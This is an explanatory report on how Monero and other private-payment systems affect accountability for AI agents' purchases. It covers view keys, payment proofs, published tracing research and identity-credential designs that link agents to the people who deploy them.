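The auditor also can't reliably see what the wallet spends. Monero's *How to make a view-only wallet* explains that the balance will be wrong if the wallet has made any payments. Suppose the agent's wallet receives a coin of 0.5 XMR, pays 0.13 XMR for the server (about $40 at April's price) and sends itself 0.37 XMR in change, ignoring the fee. The view key shows the change as another incoming coin, so the auditor sees 0.5 and 0.37 XMR arrive and nothing leave. This gives a balance of 0.87 XMR when the wallet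 has 0.37.

An auditor could notice that the payment that produced the change has the 0.5 XMR coin in its ring. That is strong evidence that the coin was spent, but it is available only when there is change. When a payment uses up a coin exactly, the wallet software adds a dummy coin worth nothing and sends it to a random address, so the auditor finds nothing new with the view key. The spent coin will appear in that payment's ring, but it also appears as a decoy in about 15 strangers' rings, and the auditor can't tell which payment spent it.

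If a principal supervising an agent keeps only the view key and the agent's software has the spend key, the principal can see the budget arrive but can't reliably see what the agent does with it. On Ethereum, the holder of an ERC-5564 viewing key learns which one-time addresses belong to the payee, and the public ledger then shows every payment out of them. Other private systems also have fuller viewing keys. *View-Only Wallets*, from the documentation of the privacy system RAILGUN, describes a shareable viewing key that gives access to both balances and transaction history.

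### Key images and proofs of single payments

A Monero owner can show an auditor which coins the wallet has spent by exporting key images. Only someone with the spend key can compute a coin's key image, because the computation uses the coin's private key x, which depends on the spend key. The owner gives the auditor a list of key images for the wallet's coins, and the auditor's software looks for each one on the ledger. If a key image is there, the wallet spent that coin in the entry where it appears. The auditor can then work out how much each payment took from the wallet, but not who received it, because the ledger shows only one-time addresses. The owner has to export again whenever new coins arrive. An auditor with the view key can tell if the list leaves out a coin.

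Opening a whole wallet is excessive when the dispute is about one payment. A reviewer who annotated van Saberhagen's paper asked how someone could prove from the ledger that they had paid a water bill. Monero's *Wallet RPC*, the manual for the currency's wallet software, describes several proofs that do this or something similar. They are compared here with the view key:

| Disclosure | Who can produce it | What the auditor learns | What stays hidden |
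|---|---|---|---|
| View key | The wallet's owner, or anyone the owner gave it to | Every incoming coin, its amount and its date | Who paid, and whether the wallet has spent the coin |
| View key with exported key images | Someone with the spend key | Also when the wallet spent each coin, and the true balance | Who paid, and whom the wallet paid |
| Transaction key (r) | The payer | That a payment sent a certain amount to a certain address | The payer's other payments |
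| Outbound payment proof | The payer | The same | The same, and r itself |
| Inbound payment proof | The payee | The same | The payer, and the payee's view key |
| Spend proof | The payer | That the prover made a certain payment | The payee |
| Reserve proof | The wallet's owner | That the wallet controls at least a certain sum | Who paid the money in |

The transaction key is the random number r from the payment. Anyone who has r and the payee's address can redo the calculation of P and check that the result is on the ledger. Nobody can recover r from the ledger, so if an agent runs on a temporary machine and the operator deletes the machine and the wallet's records, this check is no longer possible.

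Outbound and inbound proofs are signatures used in place of the bare key. Wownero's *Tx proof (revised)*, a developers' note in the code of a Monero offshoot, says the software makes an inbound proof if the payee's address belongs to the prover's own wallet and an outbound one otherwise. The prover can sign a message with the proof, and the check fails if the auditor enters a different message. An auditor who chooses the message can therefore rule out an old proof made for someone else. Salvium (2025), a related currency project, reports that people seldom use such proofs, but exchanges need them when a customer insists that a deposit arrived. The exchange can settle the question without seeing anyone's view key.

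A payment proof can be valid even if the payee can't use the money. The payee may already have spent it, or a time lock may block it. The coin may also be "burnt", which happens when a payer creates two coins with the same one-time address. Both coins have the same private key and therefore the same key image, so the network lets the payee spend only one of them.

Like any other signature, a spend proof shows only that somebody had the key, so anyone with a copy could have produced it.

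### What CARROT would change

Monero's developers plan to introduce CARROT, a new set of rules for addresses and wallet keys, in the same upgrade as FCMP++. CARROT would add optional outgoing view keys. According to Monero's explainer, these would let a chosen auditor see both incoming and outgoing transfers without being able to spend.

Monero can't offer this today because the private key that produces a coin's key image also spends the coin. An owner can hand over finished key images, but can't give an auditor the power to compute them without also giving away the money. The solution is to build the spend key from two parts. The formula appears in *Jamtis*, a draft by tevador last revised in June 2026, which specifies a later address format that works with CARROT:

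S = k₁ · G + k₂ · T

T is another fixed point. The wallet needs k₁ to compute key images and k₂ to authorise spending. An auditor who receives k₁ and the viewing keys can see every coin the wallet receives and spends, but can't spend any. A principal could monitor an agent's spending in the same way, without waiting for someone to export key images.

Jamtis would also let owners disclose less. One level of access shows incoming payments but not change or spending, which would suit a shop's payment processor. A lower level lets an outside service discard most coins that don't belong to the wallet, without learning which of the remaining coins belong to it or how much they are worth.

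CARROT also prevents the attack that links subaddresses, and it gives some protection against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could derive v from V, so anyone who had one and knew a payee's address could read the payee's incoming payments. CARROT protects payments made under it only if the address stays secret. A hosting company has to show its address to customers, so it would need Jamtis, which is designed to protect payments even to published addresses. Neither scheme can protect payments already on the ledger, because an adversary can copy them now and decrypt them later.

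None of this is available to Monero users yet. Monero.how reported in February that the developers were aiming for mid-2026, a date they have since missed. Monero Research Lab's *Carrot Spec Peer Review* (2024) raised money for an outside firm, CypherStack, to review the specification. In *Carrot follow-up audit*, CARROT's lead designer, jeffro256, wrote that the firm finished in November 2024 but misunderstood a couple of points because the specification was unclear. In August 2025, jeffro256 proposed a second review to cover later changes. Monero's payment proofs will probably need changes too, since Salvium, which adopted CARROT before Monero, had to rework its own proofs to support the new addresses.

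After the upgrade, existing addresses will remain valid, but owners who want a full view-only wallet will have to create a new wallet and move their money into it.

### Do view keys reconcile privacy with accountability?

A principal who wants to be audited can disclose most of what an auditor needs. The investment firm whose agent buys satellite images could give its accountant the view key and key images for the agent's wallet, along with an outbound proof for each purchase. The accountant could then check the agent's spending in detail, while the image sellers and rival firms would see no more than before. On Base, the firm can't show its transactions to the accountant alone, because everyone can see them.

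A view key never expires, so whoever has it can read the wallet's past and future incoming payments. An owner who regrets sharing it has to move to a new wallet to keep future payments private. Payment proofs are safer for a single dispute, and a court asking about one $40 rental has little reason to demand the view key.

View keys work much less well as a check on someone with something to hide. The auditor has to know that the wallet exists, and only the owner has complete evidence of that. Creating a wallet means generating some random numbers, which is free, needs no registration and leaves no trace on the ledger. A deployer could show an auditor a wallet with nothing suspicious in it and have the agent pay for servers from another. The methods in the table can all prove that something happened, but not that a person has no other wallet. CARROT wouldn't change this, because it would give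 an auditor a complete view of one wallet but no list of the owner's wallets.

Compulsion fails for a similar reason. A court can order a known deployer to hand over keys, and may be able to punish a refusal, but it can't do this if nobody knows who has the keys. It can't get them from Monero's developers or the computers that run the network either, because neither receives users' keys.

Mongardini and colleagues argue more broadly that stealth addresses protect privacy but do nothing to ensure that a payment meets legal requirements. They propose adding certified attributes, such as nationality, to stealth addresses on Bitcoin by using certificates from an authority in the address calculation. This moves the check to before the payment, when the payer still needs something from the payee. A view key helps only after the payment, when a deployer whose agent has caused harm may have good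 reason to withhold it.

### The rented server, with a cooperative deployer

Suppose the deployer is a market-research firm whose agent rented the server to collect prices, and a stranger then broke into the server and used it to attack the shop. The shop publishes the server's internet address. The firm finds that address in its agent's logs and comes forward, partly to show that it didn't order the attack.

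The hosting company identifies the ledger entry and produces an inbound proof that the entry paid it 0.13 XMR. The shop's investigator sends the firm a case number, and the firm signs a spend proof for the same entry with the case number as the message. The ring alone left the investigator with 16 equally likely coins. The spend proof shows that whoever replied controls the wallet that paid, and the firm gave its legal name in the reply.

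The firm can also hand over the view key and the key images. These show that the wallet received 0.5 XMR, made one payment and still has 0.37 XMR, so the wallet didn't pay for a second server. The disclosure adds nothing to the ledger, so the firm's competitors learn none of this. The investigator can't rule out a second wallet, and needs the server's and the agent's logs to decide whether the break-in story is true. But the payment is no longer in doubt, and the shop knows whom to sue if the story is false.

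### The rented server, with a silent deployer

Suppose the deployer ordered the attack and says nothing. The hosting company can produce the same inbound proof, but this proves only that the company received the money, which nobody disputes. If the company hands over its view key, the investigator will also see the payments from all its other customers, but not who made any of them.

The ledger entry includes two new coins, one for the hosting company and one that is presumably the payer's change. The change coin belongs to the person the investigator is looking for, but the investigator needs that person's view key to recognise it, and can't demand the key without first knowing who holds it.

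In principle, the owners of the 15 decoys could expose the real coin if every one of them showed that their own coin has a different key image from the one in the payment. But the investigator doesn't know who they are either, and they have no reason to open their records, since a wallet picked their coins at random. Even if they all did, the investigator would know which coin was spent but still not who owned it.

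If a tip leads the investigator to a suspect, the suspect can open their wallet to show that it never made the payment. This doesn't prove their innocence, because a guilty suspect could open a different wallet from the one that paid.

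## What investigators have been able to trace

If a deployer stays silent, an investigator has to work from the traces the payment left. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists three places to look: companies that dealt with the payer, patterns on the ledger, and the network that carries payments between computers. Researchers have used ledger patterns to work out most of Monero's early payment history. They have recovered far less from recent years, and nearly all of it is probabilistic.

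### Early Monero

Möser, Soska and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain*, analysed the ledger from its launch in 2014 to 15 April 2017. For most of that time payers could spend coins without decoys, and 64% of all coins spent had none. This set off the chain reactions that Mackenzie and Noether had warned about. By repeatedly ruling out decoys that had been spent elsewhere, the researchers' program identified the real coin with certainty in 63% of the 6.26 million spends with at least one decoy. Extra decoys probably helped less than their users expected, since the program still identified the real coin in about 24% of spends with ten or more.

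The age of the coins revealed even more. In the rings that the program had solved, the real coin was the newest member 92% of the time. That figure overstates the rate for Monero as a whole, because rings full of old decoys are easier both to solve and to guess. Möser and colleagues corrected for this with a simulation and estimated that guessing the newest coin would be right for 80% of all spends with decoys. They also tested the guess on payments of their own. It was right 95% of the time when they waited half an hour on average before spending a coin, but only 42% of the time when they waited a day, though the second figure comes from just 12 payments.

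Monero's developers closed the first gap by requiring at least two decoys from 2016 and introducing hidden amounts in January 2017. Hidden amounts happened to help because coins that had them could only have each other as decoys. All of these coins dated from after the two-decoy minimum, so nobody could have spent one without decoys. The age problem took longer to fix, and the developers changed the rule for choosing decoys several times between 2016 and 2018 to favour newer coins.

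These changes did not protect payments already on the ledger. Möser and colleagues estimated that over 200,000 transactions between July 2016 and February 2017 may have been exposed. At the peak, about a quarter of daily transactions were probably related to AlphaBay, an illegal online market that police shut down in July 2017.

### Ledger splits and wallet bugs

In spring 2018, two groups copied Monero's ledger and continued it separately as MoneroV and Monero Original. Anyone who had owned a coin before the split could spend it on Monero's ledger and again on a copy. Both spends would have the same key image, so an observer could match their rings and know that the real coin was in both.

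Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, combined this with the older elimination methods. They identified the real coin in 73,321 (4.7%) of the 1,565,858 spends with decoys that Monero users made between April and August 2018. The older methods alone would have identified it in 1.6%. Guessing that the newest coin was the real one no longer beat chance. However, most of the spends they solved involved coins from before the split, which were older than the coins people normally spend, so they acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the guess still worked.

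Later leaks came from faulty software. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (Hammad and Victor, 2024) examined the ledger up to October 2023 for TRM Labs. The most revealing fault was an off-by-one error in the code behind many popular wallets. Monero users can spend a coin once it is ten blocks old, or about 20 minutes. For almost four years, until a fix in April 2023, the code never picked a decoy of exactly that age, so a ten-block-old coin in a ring was almost certainly the one being spent. This exposed about 1.37 million spends. On a test network where the researchers knew which coins were being spent, the inference failed in only 2 of 92,954 rings.

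Hammad and Victor could also rule out some decoys in other rings, such as coins that only miners were likely to spend. But even after applying every method, they found that an average of more than 14 of the 16 coins in a ring could still have been the one actually spent in October 2023.

Their results also show how an accuracy figure can mislead. One method for identifying miners who combine their earnings had a precision of 94.6%, yet it picked the wrong coin as the real one in all 142 cases the researchers could check. The score is high because it counts every ring member, so a wrong pick mislabels only two coins, the one picked and the real one, while all the other decoys still count as correct. An expert witness who quoted the 94.6% without explaining this would give the court a badly wrong impression.

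### The odds today

The best current estimate of how often an observer could pick out the real coin in a ring comes from Rucknium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher with the Monero Research Lab. Wallets still choose decoys by a rule based on how people spent Monero in its first three years, when the network handled less than a tenth of its 2025 traffic. Spending habits have changed since then, so some ages are more common among real coins than among decoys. Rucknium estimated the age distribution of real coins from the rings themselves. An observer who always picked the most likely member would be right in 23.5% of the rings that the standard wallet software has made since August 2022, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

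An observer who always picks the likeliest of a ring's 16 members finds the real one about 24% of the time, but can't tell which guesses were right (Monero Project, 2025). A better rule for choosing decoys would cut the success rate to 7.6%. Introducing it safely would require a network upgrade, and the developers expected the next upgrade to replace rings altogether.

The "effective ring size" is more than 14 according to Hammad and Victor but 4.2 according to Rucknium. They don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Suppose an observer thinks one coin in a ring has a 50% chance of being real and the other 15 are equally likely. Hammad and Victor count the coins that nobody has ruled out, which gives 16. Rucknium divides one by the chance that the best guess is right, which gives 2. Möser and colleagues used a third measure:

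effective size = 1 + 2 · (0 · p₀ + 1 · p₁ + 2 · p₂ + …)

Here p₀ is the probability of the most likely coin, p₁ that of the next, and so on. The sum in brackets is the average number of wrong guesses before the right one. In this example it is 4, so the effective size is 9. Rucknium's measure suits an investigator who wants a lead, but a defendant's lawyer would point out that all 16 coins are still possible.

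### Patterns around a known crime

Some researchers look for payments that resemble those of known criminals, without trying to identify the real coin. Venturi, Jerico-Yoldi and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, started with 19 Monero transactions from August to November 2017 that an earlier investigator had linked to the proceeds of the WannaCry ransomware. They added 150 random transactions from the same months. They recorded features of each transaction, such as its fee, number of rings and the ages of the ring members, along with similar data about later transactions connected to it through rings. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the test data they had set aside, every transaction it flagged was from the WannaCry group (a precision of 1.0), and it found 75% of that group's transactions.

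This is weak evidence that the method would work on the whole ledger. With so little data, finding 75% probably means finding three transactions out of four. The test probably included only about 30 ordinary transactions, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such transactions would have a 40% chance of making no errors on 30. If investigators ran that classifier on 20,000 payments, it would flag about 600 innocent ones. Venturi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the classifier may have learned the habits of one group in one campaign. The rings of 2017 were also much smaller than today's.

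The original tracing of the 19 transactions relied heavily on publicly available data from ShapeShift, an exchange the group had used to convert Bitcoin into Monero and back. The classifier could only look for more transactions like those 19.

### Internet addresses

Every payment enters the network from a computer with an internet address. Monero makes the address hard to find by passing each new payment along a chain of computers before broadcasting it. Some users also connect through Tor, a volunteer-run system that relays traffic through several machines to hide its origin.

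Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, found a weakness in how Monero and Tor work together that does not involve rings. Some computers that run Monero over Tor treat their own payments differently from payments they pass on for others, so a well-placed attacker can tell which payments started there. In tests on their own machines, the researchers then matched a computer to its internet address in more than 90% of attempts, with no false matches.

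However, Shi and colleagues had set up the target computers to enter Tor through a relay that they controlled. A real attacker would need the target to choose one of the attacker's relays by chance. They put the chance at 6% or 12%, depending on the type of target, for an attacker running 179 relays, and at 27% or 46% for one running 1,000. They say that the attack doesn't expose every Monero payment sent over Tor.

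Somebody may already be watching the Monero network on a large scale. Kopyciok, Schmid and Victor (*Friend or Foe?*, 2025) recorded Monero traffic at five locations in June 2025 and found that 1,877 of the 13,050 computers they observed (14.4%) didn't behave like standard Monero software. At least 1,582 of these appeared to belong to a single operator. These computers' behaviour would suit surveillance, but the study doesn't show that the operator has identified any payers.

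An internet address may also be less useful when the payer is an agent. A person's home connection leads to a household, but an agent often runs on a rented machine, so its address leads to another hosting company, which may also have taken payment in Monero.

### Withdrawals from Railgun

Railgun is a pool on Ethereum that works without rings. Users deposit money from ordinary visible addresses, can pay each other privately inside the pool, and can later withdraw to visible addresses. In principle, a withdrawal could come from any earlier deposit.

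Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, examined 47,596 withdrawals up to spring 2026 and linked 17.65% of them to a single source, using only public data. In 6.1% of withdrawals, the money went back to an address that had made a deposit. These links are certain, although about a quarter of them reflect Railgun's compliance check, which allows flagged deposits to return only to where they came from. In 9%, the depositing and withdrawing addresses had also dealt with each other directly outside the pool. Other links came from addresses that had paid the withdrawal fee, or from amounts that matched. (Some withdrawals fall into more than one of these groups.)

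Matching amounts also reduced the number of likely sources for withdrawals that the researchers couldn't link to a single one. They measured this in bits of entropy, where each bit lost halves the effective number of candidates. With one choice of settings, the median loss was 3.42 bits, which makes that number about 11 times smaller. This probably overstates what an observer could learn, because the calculation considered only deposits from the previous 30 days. Where the researchers knew the true source from a reused address, at least a tenth of users had waited longer than that to withdraw.

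*The Anonymity Gap* (2026), which covers Railgun and a similar pool called Hinkal, found that users lose some anonymity even when they are careful. In one group of Hinkal transactions, an average of 485 addresses had made deposits before each transaction, but only 198 had deposited the same token.

### Does regular behaviour expose agents?

Huseynov and colleagues conclude from earlier research that regular behaviour can defeat cryptographic privacy. The nominal anonymity set is everyone who, under the protocol, could have made a payment. The effective set is smaller if people's behaviour makes some of them much more likely than others to have made it. On early Monero, researchers could successfully guess that the newest coin in a transaction was the one being spent, because people spent quickly. Railgun users who reused an address typically withdrew within a day of depositing, which leaves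 few plausible sources for a withdrawal even in a large pool. In Zcash, researchers could recognise withdrawals by founders and miners because the withdrawals followed periodic patterns.

Agents could be more regular than any of these groups. Suppose an agent pays for a server every 24 hours, always using the change from its previous payment. The real coin in each ring will then be about a day old, and an observer who knows the schedule can favour ring members of that age. An agent that makes payments in quick succession may have to wait for its change to become spendable, so it will often spend coins at the youngest possible age, which was the habit the wallet bug exposed.

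The danger may be smaller than this suggests, for two reasons. First, Monero's ledger doesn't show which payments came from the same wallet, so an outsider can't easily discover the schedule. The hosting company might notice the schedule in its sales records, but it already knows about those payments. Second, a regular schedule only exposes an agent if few others share it. If a thousand agents run the same software and all pay at midnight, each is harder to pick out.

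No published study has measured how much anonymity agents lose through regular payments on Monero or in a pool like Railgun. The closest evidence comes from transparent ledgers. Ling and colleagues scored x402 payers by how unevenly they spread their payments over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of publicly advertised services, but only 0.12 for wallets in linked clusters and 0.08 for wallets making fictitious payments. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) also groups automated accounts by features such as the average time between their transactions.

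Timing can help distinguish machines from people when an observer can see each account's full history. Working out which machine made a particular private payment is much harder. The shop's investigator already assumes that an agent rented the server, so would gain almost nothing from confirming it.

### From a likely coin to a named principal

Suppose the $40 server rental has a ring of 16, and the likeliest member is a coin that an exchange sent to a named customer. On Rucknium's average, the chance that this coin paid for the server is 23.5%, so the customer probably had nothing to do with it. If the likeliest coin instead came from another private payment, the investigator would have to guess again. If each guess has the same odds, three in a row would all be right about 1.3% of the time.

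The ring is more useful for checking a suspicion based on other evidence. Möser and colleagues considered an investigator who had an exchange's withdrawal records and a merchant's payment records, and wanted to know whether money had moved from the exchange to the merchant.

The shop's investigator would need similar records. The hosting company may have logged the address the renter connected from, and an internet provider may know who was using that address. Suppose these logs show that the renter and the exchange's customer used the same small internet provider, and assume that only one in 20 unrelated people would use it. If this evidence is independent of the ring, the probability that the customer was the payer rises from 23.5% to about 86%. That figure could change considerably if the one-in-20 assumption is wrong.

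The agent's messages when it ordered the server could be more informative than the payment. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that x402 requests include a web address, a description and a reason for the payment, which the seller and the facilitator receive as readable text. A Monero purchase needs no facilitator, but the hosting company might have kept a similar message.

Even if the investigator knew for certain who the payer was, they would not know who was responsible for the agent, and the same is true on a transparent ledger. They would still need the agent's instructions and logs to learn who deployed it and whether anyone told it to attack the shop. If the deployer withholds them, the company that supplies the agent's AI model may have some. None of the tracing studies tried to establish who was responsible for an agent. Huseynov and colleagues state that they link addresses, not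 individuals, and Shi and colleagues stop at an internet address.

### What would still work after FCMP++

FCMP++ would stop the ring-based methods from working, but only for new payments. Venturi and colleagues' classifier would also lose most of its features, because it relies on the ages of ring members and links between rings.

The network attacks would survive, since they depend on how computers pass payments along. Monero's developers would have to fix those weaknesses separately.

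The Railgun results suggest what else investigators might be able to trace under FCMP++, because Railgun already hides each withdrawal among all earlier deposits, much as FCMP++ would hide each spend among all eligible coins. Most of the Railgun links came from visible addresses, which Monero doesn't have. But an investigator with records from both an exchange and the hosting company could still match times and amounts, for example if a customer withdraws 0.13 XMR from the exchange and the hosting company receives 0.13 XMR half an hour later. That match would be only a coincidence worth investigating, and a customer who withdrew a larger sum a month earlier wouldn't leave one.

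## Credentials that link an agent to its principal

Tracing begins after the harm and, on Monero, usually identifies a coin that is probably the wrong one. The alternative is to record who is behind an agent before it buys anything. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define it as authenticating an identity, for example by checking a company's registration, and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which leads to a person through a registry without showing their name.

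A credential can apply to a single agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools, because two customers may use the same product very differently. It can also link the agent to more than one party, such as the employee who uses it and their employer.

Identity binding doesn't require publishing the identity. A seller might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Or a trusted intermediary might hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers do with their customers' details. Chan and colleagues don't specify who could ask the intermediary for a name, or on what grounds.

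### One credential, from issue to use

A credential is a signed statement that other people can check. Suppose the market-research firm wants its agent to rent servers from a hosting company that asks for one:

1. An issuer, such as a bank, checks the firm's registration documents. It then signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to the firm.
2. The agent's software generates its own key pair. The firm signs a delegation, which states that the agent's key may spend up to $50 a day on servers until 31 December.
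3. The agent orders a server and sends both statements. It also signs the order, together with a random number that the hosting company has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old order.
4. The hosting company checks the three signatures, the spending limit and the expiry date, and makes sure that the firm hasn't cancelled the delegation.
5. It files the statements and the signed order with its record of the payment.

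The fourth step tests the others, each of which supplies one link in the attribution chain. The company's file links the payment to the order, the agent's signature links the order to the agent's key, the delegation links that key to the firm's key, and the issuer's statement links the firm's key to a legal name.

If someone uses the server to attack the shop, the shop's investigator can follow this chain without analysing a ledger, so it works equally well whether the firm paid in USDC or Monero.

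Like a payment, the signed order proves only that someone had the agent's key. The delegation proves that the firm allowed the agent to rent servers, but not that the firm ordered an attack, and the attack itself may leave no signature.

The issuer may also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. An issuer that verifies principals cheaply and badly would probably attract the deployers with the most to hide, as would a hosting company that doesn't ask for credentials.

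### Registries, mandates and certificates

Published designs differ most in whether anyone checks who the principal is.

ERC-8004, the public register of agents, doesn't require such a check and lists owners only by their ledger addresses. According to *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the register also lets agents submit proof of the work they have done. The paper argues that such systems establish that an agent is technically valid, but don't tie its actions to a person who can be held liable. This seems right, because a seller who looks up an ERC-8004 entry learns that somebody registered the agent, and may learn what other customers thought of it, but doesn't learn whom to sue.

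In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate that authorises the agent's payment, and the mandate stays off the ledger, according to *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025). The mandate helps a seller whose customer later denies having approved a purchase. The signature alone doesn't reveal the user's legal name, so someone else has to know whose key made it to identify the user.

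Acharya proposes enforcing mandates on the ledger itself, in a design called TIVA. The agent's money sits in a smart contract that releases it only with evidence of the user's intent. The user can sign a mandate for one task, such as buying up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named vendor before a certain date. For routine spending, the user can set a standing rule, such as 10 USDC a day for cloud services. The contract rejects any payment outside these terms and logs the payments it allows.

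Acharya argues that a thief who steals the agent's key gains nothing without the user's credential. That holds only if the two are stored separately. The agent needs to present its credential and may also store its mandates, so someone who breaks into its machine could plausibly take these along with the key. They could then spend up to the limit until the user noticed and cancelled the delegation. The user's loss would be small, but the purchase would appear correctly authorised in the records. TIVA is also untested, since Acharya analyses its security in words and leaves a prototype to future work.

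In *AESP* (Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol), a design by Wang (2026), the owner signs a certificate for each agent. It contains the owner's and agent's public keys, the agent's permissions, its spending limit and an expiry date. An agent can have sub-agents, up to five levels deep, but the owner has to sign for each one. Sub-agents' spending counts towards the parent's budget, so an agent can't exceed its limit by creating more of them. Anyone checking a certificate must already know and trust the owner's key.

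The table compares these designs with Binding Agent ID (BAID), the system that Lin and colleagues built:

| Design | Who verifies the principal | What a seller sees | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Nobody | The agent's entry and its owner's address | A public entry on the ledger |
| AP2 | Whoever can vouch for the user's key | A mandate signed by the user | The mandate, off the ledger |
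| TIVA | Nobody, unless the user adds a verified identity | The agent's identifier and proof of permission | Credentials off the ledger, and a public log of payments |
| BAID | An approved institution, which keeps the name private | Proof of which program ran, and a permission signed by the user | A public record of each user's agents |
| AESP | Nobody | A certificate with the owner's public key | Payments on the ledger, and encrypted notes for the owner |

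BAID is the only one of the five with a built-in check of the principal's legal identity. Even there, the seller doesn't receive a name, and a victim would presumably have to get it from the institution that made the check. (Other designs give this power to an appointed party, the opener, who can reveal who made an otherwise anonymous signature.)

### What Binding Agent ID proves

Lin and colleagues designed BAID to provide stronger evidence than a key, because someone who copies an agent's key can run different software and still produce valid signatures. BAID identifies an agent partly by a fingerprint of its program and requires the agent to prove that it is running that program.

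It does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agent runs its program inside software that produces a proof of each calculation. The first proof covers the user's face, the second covers the agent's settings, and each later one covers a turn of the agent's work. Every proof also confirms the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a step. An AI model is too large to run this way, so the agent calls it over the internet and proves that the reply came from the model provider's server.

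For the face check, the agent's software turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers, v, and compares it with the list w that the user registered earlier. The proof shows that the two are similar enough:

(v · w) / (|v| |w|) ≥ τ

The left side is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction, and τ is the threshold for a match. The formula shows only that the agent's software had two similar lists, not that v came from a live camera. Someone who copied w from the agent's files could submit it as both lists and score 1. The design can prove where internet data came from, but the formula includes no similar proof for the camera. The proof of which program ran doesn't depend on the face check and seems more valuable.

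Lin and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on an ordinary Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Time to run | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB |
| Settings check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB |
| First turn of work | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB |

The whole session ran for less than a tenth of a second but took about 2 minutes 43 seconds to prove. Checking the last proof, which covers everything before it, took 93 milliseconds. The agent therefore does nearly all the computation, rather than the seller.

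If the same pattern held for longer tasks, a task of 100 turns would take over an hour to prove, and the final proof would be about 25 megabytes. That might be acceptable for a large contract, but it makes little sense for an x402 purchase worth a few cents.

Registration costs money too. Ethereum measures the work behind a transaction in units called gas, and a simple transfer uses 21,000. On a test network, registering a user took 390,325 units and registering an agent took 507,763, about as much as 24 simple transfers. Removing an agent took 124,117. These costs are modest for an agent that works for a year but high for one that runs for a minute.

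### What NIST and others have asked for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem, but mostly for agents inside companies. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), NIST asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to ensure "non-repudiation", which means that nobody can later deny an action they authorised.

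The concept paper proposes a demonstration project based on existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets a user give one service limited access to an account on another. It doesn't commit NIST to any answer. The first stage excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues might include public-facing agents later. A hosting company that sells to any agent with money is dealing with the outside agents that the first stage excludes.

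The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post published on 27 August by two of the paper's authors, discusses the responses. It argues against the common practice of giving an agent its user's password, because the records then can't distinguish the agent from the user. It calls for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, likewise recommends that agents act openly "on behalf of" a user.

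The NIST post acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, since a business has little control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings. Work on binding such agents to their users is at an early stage. An approval is poor evidence of what the principal intended if they clicked "allow" without reading, and the post warns that people start doing this when they are asked to approve too many requests.

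NIST published its next post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. The project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, includes a summary of the comments but still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the official Doug Cossa said agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

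Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, investigators should be able to trace an action to a particular agent, the party it was acting for and the permission it had. Each agent should have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and can't be passed on. The credentials should also help others check whom they are dealing with and step in when an agent malfunctions.

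Under the Singapore principle, developers should build the systems that issue credentials, deployers should renew and withdraw them, and cloud companies should tie each credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere. Some software creates and deletes agents too quickly for lasting credentials to be practical, so these agents need temporary ones. If one of them causes damage, attribution depends on someone having kept its records after it was deleted.

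The principle is guidance, not law. China may adopt a more centralised version. Its internet regulator has called for a national platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. A standards committee is also drafting rules for agent identity codes.

### One credential and several sellers

A credential can identify the principal even when the payment is anonymous, but it can also undo much of the anonymity. Suppose the investment firm's agent buys images from two rival satellite companies and pays both in Monero. The companies can't tell from the ledger that they have the same customer. But if the agent showed both of them the credential described earlier, they could find out by comparing records, because each would have the same agent's key, firm's key and issuer's statement.

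Any one of these is enough to match the files. The companies might compare customers, one might buy the other, or a thief might publish both databases. The firm's purchases can be combined without its name, and if one of the companies knows the name, it can be linked to all of them. This is still better for the firm than paying on Base, because only sellers who saw the credential can make the match, but suppliers are among the people the firm most wants to hide its purchases from.

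Giving the agent a new key for each seller would remove only one of the three matches. The firm's key would still appear on every delegation.

TIVA and BAID both use zero-knowledge proofs, mainly to hide the contents of a credential. In TIVA, an agent can prove that it may spend at least $500 without revealing its limit. The smart contract still has to recognise the agent, though, and Acharya expects outsiders to see that a particular agent paid a particular service.

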